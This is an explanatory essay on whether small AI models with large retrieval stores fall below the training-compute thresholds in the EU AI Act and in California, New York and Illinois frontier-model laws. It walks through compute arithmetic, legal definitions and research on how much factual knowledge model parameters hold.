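# Small AI models with large retrieval stores and the compute thresholds in AI law

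## What a compute threshold counts and what a retrieval store adds

A compute threshold in AI law identifies models by how much computation went into training them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and American measures have tended to set the threshold at 10^26. Developers of models above the threshold take on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

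A retrieval store is a searchable body of text outside the model. When a user asks a question, software searches the store and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can use them as well as what it learned in training. Building a store takes little compute compared with training a model, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. A small model with a very large store might therefore do what a much larger model does while staying far below any compute threshold. Whether it can depends on how much of a large model's ability is remembered fact and how much is something a store can't supply.

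### How training compute adds up

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate of what this costs. Running one token forward through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. That costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens of training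 text:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the active parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. PPC Land reports the Commission's figure as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches 6ND.

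The estimate is rough and leaves out some smaller operations, including the extra work of relating tokens to one another in a long input. Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, compared the two methods for 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable for laws whose thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

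### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for danger, which nobody can measure directly before a model exists. They settled on compute largely because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve is shallow, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. But it is predictable, and lower loss has tended to come with broader ability.

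Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for basing legal thresholds on training compute, after other researchers had suggested such thresholds and the EU and the US had written them into rules. Besides tracking capability, compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because a run that uses tens of thousands of chips has to be planned. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it afterwards without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices.

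They acknowledge that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore propose to use the threshold only as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and then to use evaluations to decide what precautions those models need. A legal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny and not as an end in itself.

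It is acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models, because the evaluations will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because no later step is sure to catch it. The filter therefore depends on compute being hard to game, which Heim and Koessler also claim. They argue that a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable model, provided the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. Adding a retrieval store meets this condition, because it doesn't change how the model learns, but the store may make up for the capability lost by training with less compute. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them. Training compute is a property of the model, so it doesn't account for the store, which is part of the system.

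### How a retrieval pipeline works

The preparation happens once, before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, typically a few hundred tokens long, because a whole book is too large a unit to search and a single sentence often makes no sense alone. A small neural network called an embedder converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The embedder is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors, so a passage about "heart attacks" gets a vector close to that of a passage about "myocardial infarction", even though the two terms share no words. The vectors go into an index, a data structure that groups similar vectors so that a search doesn't have to compare the question with every passage.

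The same embedder turns each question into a vector, and the index returns the passages with the closest vectors, say a hundred of them. This search is fast but somewhat imprecise, because the embedder computed the passage vectors without reference to the question. A second network, the reranker, therefore takes the question together with each of these passages and scores how well they fit. The best passages, perhaps ten, go into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

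Each stage can fail. Splitting the text can separate a claim from the condition that qualifies it. The search returns passages that resemble the question, which may not answer it. A multi-step problem may need a fact whose relevance only becomes clear partway through, so many systems let the model issue new searches as it works.

### What the store costs

By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

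Adding a store of a trillion tokens to the model means running all of that text through an embedder, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The embedder processes the text without training on it, so this takes only the compute for a forward pass, 2NT, where N is the number of parameters in the embedder and T is the number of tokens in the store. The total is 2 × (0.6 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

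| | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2% | 0.72% |
| Embedding the store | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.012% | 0.0012% |
| Both together | about 7.2 × 10^23 | about 7% | about 0.7% |

The store adds less than two-tenths of one percent to the total. A legislator who decided tomorrow to count embedding as training would change nothing, because the store would have to grow more than 7,000-fold before the sum reached 10^25. Adding parameters is another matter. At the same 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses 10^25 at about 111 billion active parameters. In money, at Heim and Koessler's rate, training the small model takes about half a million dollars of chip time and embedding the store takes under a thousand. (Collecting, cleaning and hosting the text would cost a good deal more than that. With passages of 500 tokens, the store holds two billion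 of them, and the vectors alone fill about four terabytes if each has 1,024 numbers at two bytes apiece.)

Some of the compute saved in training is needed again when the system answers questions. If a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker reads a hundred 500-token passages for each question and the main model reads the best ten, the reading takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per question, before the main model writes any of its answer. This reading would equal the compute of the original training run after about five billion questions. A popular service could reach that number, but for a small group with a few thousand questions the extra compute would be negligible. Training thresholds don't count it in either case.

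### The people who want to build this

Developers might plausibly build a small model with a large retrieval store even if they weren't trying to avoid regulation. Prominent people in the field have described something close to this design as the goal, for reasons unrelated to law.

In a post on X on June 27, 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core," a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for capability. Karpathy explained the idea more fully that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy argued that training on internet text has two unrelated effects, giving the model knowledge and making it intelligent. The knowledge may even be a hindrance, because models rely on it when they should be reasoning. Karpathy would like to remove it,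 leaving a core that can solve problems and looks up what it doesn't know, and guessed that a billion parameters could be enough. On this account, today's best models are far bigger because they have to compress the whole internet, which is mostly junk: "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work."

The interview also contains an argument for why looking things up should work well. Karpathy compared what a model keeps from training to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and text in the input to working memory. Patel had quantified the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. For each token in its input, the model holds about 320 kilobytes of working state, some 35 million times as much. The ratio is limited evidence because it measures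 storage rather than understanding, but it fits the common experience that a model answers questions about a chapter far better when the chapter is in its input.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal at least twice in 2025. At the Snowflake Summit on June 2, he said the ideal was "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities," with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). He said it wouldn't matter whether the model itself had the knowledge, and called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they make slow, expensive and "very broken" ones. At an investor event the same year, he described "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context," according to Sequoia Capital's transcript, *Sam Altman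 of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025).

Both speakers were describing a direction, and both hedged. Altman told the Snowflake audience that OpenAI was not about to ship this, and told the investors "We can't get there today." A trillion-token context would also do more than a trillion-token store, because the model could draw on all of the text at once, whereas retrieval gives it only a few pages, which may be the wrong ones. Karpathy was talking about a 20-year horizon when describing a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model, and thought that some knowledge has to stay inside the model, because one that looks up everything "can't think in your head." Karpathy also expected the core to come from distillation, that is, training the small model on the outputs of a much better one. If so, someone still has to build the large model first, and that developer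 would probably be over the threshold.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Much of frontier capability is stored fact. Here "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.
2. Those facts can be moved outside the model, and a small model can still find and use them.
3. The law does not count the store.
4. The resulting system is as capable, and as risky, as a regulated one.

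If all four hold, a compute threshold misses systems of just the kind it exists to catch.

Karpathy and Altman have publicly suggested, from intuition rather than measurement, that models use parameters to store facts that could be kept elsewhere. Even if Karpathy is right that most parameters serve this purpose, moving the facts out might not save training compute. Training compute scales with parameters times tokens, and a model that no longer has to memorize the internet may still need to train on most of it to learn how to reason.

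Whether the law counts the store makes little difference to the compute total, because the arithmetic above shows that including it would add very little. The proposals point towards leaving it out anyway. Erben and colleagues would count computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters and exclude techniques that don't change them. They discuss this for ensembles, where several models answer jointly, and reason that combining models without dangerous abilities is unlikely to produce one. That seems fair for ensembles, but it is less reassuring for a store, which can hold information that no model in the system ever learned.

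The claim of equal capability matters most, and it can be quantified. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is about 14 times the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 10^26 threshold is about 139 times. For the small model to match even the weakest model at either threshold, built with the same methods, its store must improve it as much as multiplying its training compute by that factor, which researchers call a compute multiplier. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, so a multiplier of 14 is not implausible, but 139 is a lot to expect from retrieval.

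The developer of the large model can attach the same store. A small model that looks things up might match a large one answering from memory and still perform much worse than a large one that also looks things up. Which comparison matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it doesn't need to cover a small model that trails the frontier. If the purpose is to catch any model that could help someone do serious harm, leaving out the small model may well be a failure, because a system can be dangerous without being near the frontier.

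## How current laws define and count training compute

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, regulate advanced AI models based on training compute. None of their definitions of training compute mentions retrieval stores, embedders or search indexes. The state laws don't cover models below their thresholds. In the EU, the European Commission can apply the rules to individual models below the threshold, and it may consider the tools a model uses when deciding whether to do so.

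### The EU's presumption and its power to designate

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, and its provider (the firm that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't allow it to argue that its safeguards have made a frontier model harmless.

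Those guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the closest thing to an official rule for counting training compute.

The Commission also sets a lower threshold that matters for small models. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about seven times the threshold. Its provider must therefore keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though a provider that releases the model under a free and open-source license can skip the documentation. These duties don't include testing for dangerous capabilities. The summary probably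 wouldn't cover a retrieval store, because the model doesn't train on it.

For models below 10^25 FLOP, the Act relies on designation by the European Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The official criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to." In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

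A search tool easily fits that wording. A store whose passages are added to the input without a request from the model is less obviously a "tool," though it would be odd to treat the two differently.

Designation is still an uncertain way to catch a retrieval-heavy small model. A provider below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify, so the Commission has to find out about the model some other way. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The standard is also high and rises as the frontier advances, so a dangerous system that trails the best models might not meet it unless the Commission concluded that its impact was equivalent.

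The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act and took effect on July 27. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, new enforcement powers. None of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an independent guide, affects Article 51 or Annex XIII. Separately, on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

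### Three states with one definition

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier models. According to Alston & Bird, only California's SB 53 is in effect, and has been since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but many of the Illinois duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

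All three laws use essentially the same definition. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (in which the model practices tasks and an algorithm rewards good results), and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois enacted the same threshold. The California Department of Technology must review California's definition every year.

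The definition covers integer operations, so a developer can't avoid it by training in a different number format. The EU guidelines have the same effect because they count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer," whose duties include publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. These laws impose no duties on a company for a model below the compute threshold, however high its revenue.

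New York originally went further. As Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, the first version of the RAISE Act also covered models that developers made by distilling a frontier model, and those smaller models didn't have to pass 10^26 themselves. The March 2026 amendments dropped that clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. For retrieval-heavy small models this is probably the most important change in any of the state laws, since distillation is how Karpathy expects a small reasoning core to come about. Under the first version, a large lab that distilled its own frontier model and attached a store would have had duties for the small model as well. Under the final version it doesn't. (A start-up would have been exempt either way, because the original duties applied to developers that had spent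 more than $100 million on compute in total.)

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their other foundation models, including smaller ones.

The state laws' treatment of public information also matters for retrieval, even when a model is over the threshold. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "catastrophic risk" excludes the risk from information a model outputs if that information is already available in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model. This exclusion clearly covers a passage copied from a public document in the store, but it probably doesn't cover a plan that the model puts together from forty such passages, because nobody has published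 the plan in that form.

### What goes into the total

All four laws count the compute used for pretraining (the long initial run on a huge body of text), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They differ on synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment," such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities." This is broader than the proposal by Erben and colleagues, which started from computation that directly updates the parameters. The Commission uses that narrower measure only for models that don't carry systemic risk.

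If the synthetic data is private, the provider must count the compute that generated it, including the samples it threw away. A provider that generates a hundred samples and keeps the best ten counts all hundred. Synthetic data that anyone can access doesn't count, because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The guidelines also leave out:

- testing the finished model
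- experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning

The provider's estimate has to be accurate to within 30%.

The state laws don't mention synthetic data. A regulator could treat generating it as part of the original training run, but a developer could argue that the run hadn't started when the data was generated.

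To illustrate how the EU treats distillation, suppose a parent model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of private text, which make up part of the 8-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating them takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the small model's entire training run. The EU counts this compute, which brings the small model's total to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the EU threshold. If the parent also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its own training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, but none of that counts toward the small model.

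A company that distills its own model may be treated more strictly. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so whatever a provider develops from a large pretraining run legally remains the same model. The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. A lab's small distilled model might therefore inherit the classification of its large parent. The exclusion of the parent's training compute suggests the opposite, and the guidelines don't resolve the conflict.

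### A retrieval system, item by item

In the earlier example system, the generator is the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the answers.

| Step | FLOP | EU | States | How clear is the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 7.2 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts | Clear |
| Training the embedder separately | about 1.3 × 10^23 | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Inference |
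| Embedding the store | 1.2 × 10^21 | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Inference |
| Running searches for users | at least 1.4 × 10^14 per question | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Clear, because this isn't training |
| Adding documents after release | 1.2 × 10^18 per billion tokens | Doesn't count | Almost certainly doesn't count | Inference, but a safe one |

The embedder is the hardest item to classify. Its compute figure comes from one of the Commission's examples, a language model of the same size (600 million parameters) trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers can build an embedder from such a model, and the embedder then relies partly on that earlier training. The guidelines exempt auxiliary models, but the ones they name are used only to train the main model, whereas the embedder helps with every answer. The best reason to leave it out is that it never changes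 the generator's parameters. That reason no longer applies if the developer trains the two together, using errors in the answers to adjust both sets of parameters. The pair then looks more like a single model, and its joint training should count.

On its own, the embedder exceeds the training compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion because it produces vectors rather than language.

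The Commission hasn't said whether the compute used to embed the store counts as training compute in the EU. The argument against counting it seems stronger, because every activity that the recital names helps produce the model itself, and embedding the store doesn't change the model. The argument for counting it is still reasonable. The developer embeds the store before release to get better answers, and the Commission's rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines also list expected tool use among the facts that may bear on those capabilities. In the states, the answer would depend on whether a store is a "material modification" of a foundation model. New York defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is loose enough that a regulator might apply it to the whole pipeline.

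The laws treat searches during training differently from searches for users. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach the generator to search, all four jurisdictions count at least the compute used to run and update the generator during that training.

The example stays below both thresholds however these doubts are resolved. If a regulator counted the generator, the parent's private text, the embedder and the store, the total would be about 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a sixth of the EU threshold and less than 2% of the state threshold.

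A firm could also load a large private archive into the retrieval store a year after release. This could change what the system can help people do, but the model's training compute would stay the same.

### When one firm supplies the model and another the store

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

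For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on five trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tuned it on ten billion tokens to improve its searching would use 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.07% of the original compute. Attaching a store requires no training, and embedding the text would use far less than a third even if that compute counted.

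The one-third figure is only an indicator, though. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a good store might do that for some tasks. To apply this test, a regulator would have to explain how a store modifies a model whose parameters stay the same. The Commission's example of a modification is fine-tuning, and it justifies the one-third rule by referring to further training. It also expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

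Ordinarily, then, the firm that released the model remains its provider, and the firm that combines it with a store is the provider of an AI system. A system provider's duties depend largely on how people will use the product. For instance, transparency rules apply to chatbots, and stricter rules apply to uses such as hiring, education and border management. The 2026 amendments postponed the stricter rules to December 2, 2027. A firm that builds both the model and the system has both sets of duties.

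The guidelines make an exception when a developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU. If another firm then brings the combined product into the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider. A company that sells only the documents supplies no model, and the guidelines give it no role.

Designation would fit this division of labor badly. If the Commission designated a small model because of what it could do with a store, the new duties would fall on the model's provider, which might not control the store or ever have seen it.

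In California and New York, responsibility stays with the company that did the training. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations for training, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become one. Nor does a company that only hosts others' models or builds applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

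If the model is over the threshold, its developer has duties even when another firm adds the retrieval store, because New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for combination with other software. But the risk of harm from such a combination isn't a "catastrophic risk" if the frontier model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and a large developer can argue that someone else was responsible. If the model is below the threshold, neither firm has duties under the state laws, no matter how capable the combined system is.

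## How much of a model's size goes to storing facts

A retrieval store can replace much of a large model's training compute only if the model uses many of its parameters to hold facts that the store could hold instead. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights alone. Researchers have measured how much of this knowledge fits into one parameter, and whether newer models store more per parameter than older ones.

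### Measuring knowledge in bits

The information in a fact depends on how many answers were possible. A fact with two equally likely answers carries one bit, and each doubling of the number of possible answers adds another bit.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. For each person, a program randomly picked a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer and put them into English sentences. Because the choices were random, a model couldn't infer them from other facts, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. The birth date alone had 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and the five choices together came to about 47 bits. The researchers used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided that figure by its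 number of parameters.

Models of various sizes and shapes stored close to 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Shrinking each parameter to an 8-bit number after training did not reduce capacity, but shrinking it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could answer questions about the people described in the training sentences, so they had not just memorized the wording.

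Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens and calculated how many fewer bits it took to describe the strings with the model than without it. They then increased the amount of data until that saving stopped growing. The models whose capacities they tabulate have at most 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a frontier model is a large extrapolation. If the figure holds at larger sizes, an 8-billion-parameter model can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens.

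The two figures probably differ partly because the studies counted different things, since tying a birthday to the right name is harder than making a string slightly more predictable. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues on its own models, with random labels, and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Two bits per parameter is best treated as a rule of thumb that could be off by a factor of about two in either direction.

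Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies understated capacity because their models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. They trained one-layer models for up to 40,000 passes over sets of random facts and searched for the smallest model that learned every fact. The number of facts grew exponentially with the model's width (the length of the vectors it computes with). This is weak evidence against the rule of thumb of 2 bits per parameter, because the largest set had only 49,920 facts and the parameters they focus on leave out the table that holds a vector for each name, which grew with the data. An exponential law also can't hold for all the parameters together, because a 16-bit number holds at most 16 bits. Better training could therefore raise the 2-bit figure at most eightfold.

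### What a billion facts cost

Suppose a developer wants a model to store a billion facts of 20 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, those 20 billion bits take 10 billion parameters. The developer could also keep the facts as text in a retrieval store. A sample biography from Allen-Zhu and Li uses about 330 characters for six facts, or about 55 characters per fact.

| Form | Disk space |
|---|---|
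| Shortest possible code | 2.5 GB |
| 10 billion parameters at 8 bits | 10 GB |
| 10 billion parameters at 16 bits | 20 GB |
| English sentences | about 55 GB |
| English sentences with a vector index | about 110 GB |

The weights take up less space than the text, although ordinary file compression would shrink the text considerably. But disk space is cheap, and the store's advantage is that it needs less compute. At four characters per token, the sentences come to about 14 billion tokens. Presenting each fact 1,000 times means training on 14 trillion tokens. For a 10-billion-parameter model, that takes 6 × 10^10 × (1.4 × 10^13), or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the sentences once through the 0.6-billion-parameter embedder from the earlier example takes about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less.

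The compute needed to store facts in a model's weights grows with the square of the number of facts, because twice as many facts need twice the parameters and twice the training tokens. Storing about 3.5 billion facts would bring a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) to 10^25 FLOP. In practice, a retrieval store wouldn't save a developer all of that compute, because the model also learns to reason from the same text.

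### Why rare facts are the expensive ones

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Yet models of that size fail questions about many facts found in Wikipedia, so storage capacity can't be the only limit on what they know.

One reason is that most training text isn't a clean list of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold when it saw each fact 100 times, but only 1.3-fold when it saw each 1,000 times. Marking the start of each useful passage, much as a web address would identify text from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

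The other reason is that most facts seldom appear in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers deleted them for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents. People given the background text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

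Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues calculated that competitive accuracy would take about a quadrillion (10^15) parameters. That figure extends a trend from 2022 models by a factor of more than 5,000, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The slow improvement is better established. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes failures on rare facts as persistent, even though scaling has raised average performance. Rare facts are therefore where a retrieval store is most likely to save parameters.

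### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is the broadest measurement of what current models know. Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it. Li tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into. An AI model wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

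Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the smallest model that could answer it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none could answer.

Li plotted accuracy against the logarithm of size for 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The points fall close to a straight line, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points. The line can also be used to make a rough estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy, with a 90% prediction interval of about threefold either way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that decline to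 answer when unsure.

The most important finding for retrieval is that newer models don't detectably hold more obscure facts per parameter than older ones. Li added release dates to the analysis for 100 open-weight models that came out between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval still allows for slow progress. At its upper end, 0.33 points a month, a model could hold the same facts in half the parameters after about 14 months.

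The first version of the paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, which didn't hold up. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the code and found two serious problems. The scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper said a tier's score could go below zero, but the code reset negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more. They also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't believe the lower figure either, and take the change as evidence that such estimates are unreliable.

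Li conceded the point. AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, nobody had reviewed them, and the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version stops penalizing wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and reports ranges.

The result on time is much more robust. The trend stayed close to flat when Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for developer and model family, when they left out the open-weight models that had defined the tiers, and under both scoring methods.

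### The Densing Law

On other tests, small models have improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year.

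Had obscure facts followed the same law, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size, ten times the rate Li found. Li also collected developers' published scores on four other benchmarks and ran the same analysis on them:

| Benchmark | What it asks | Open models | R² with size | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
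| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

(The monthly figure for Li's own questions is slightly lower here because the set of models is different.) Models of a given size have improved faster on benchmarks that require more reasoning.

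Li's explanation is that training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. One method of long division works for every pair of numbers, and better training can find a method that takes fewer parameters. The year a college opened can't be worked out from anything else. If it could be any year since 1500, storing it takes about nine bits, however good the training is. On this account, the Densing Law and the flat trend are both right, because the law describes skills and the trend describes stored facts. Sturb and LawrenceC interpret the evidence similarly and add that nobody had meant the law to cover recall of rare facts.

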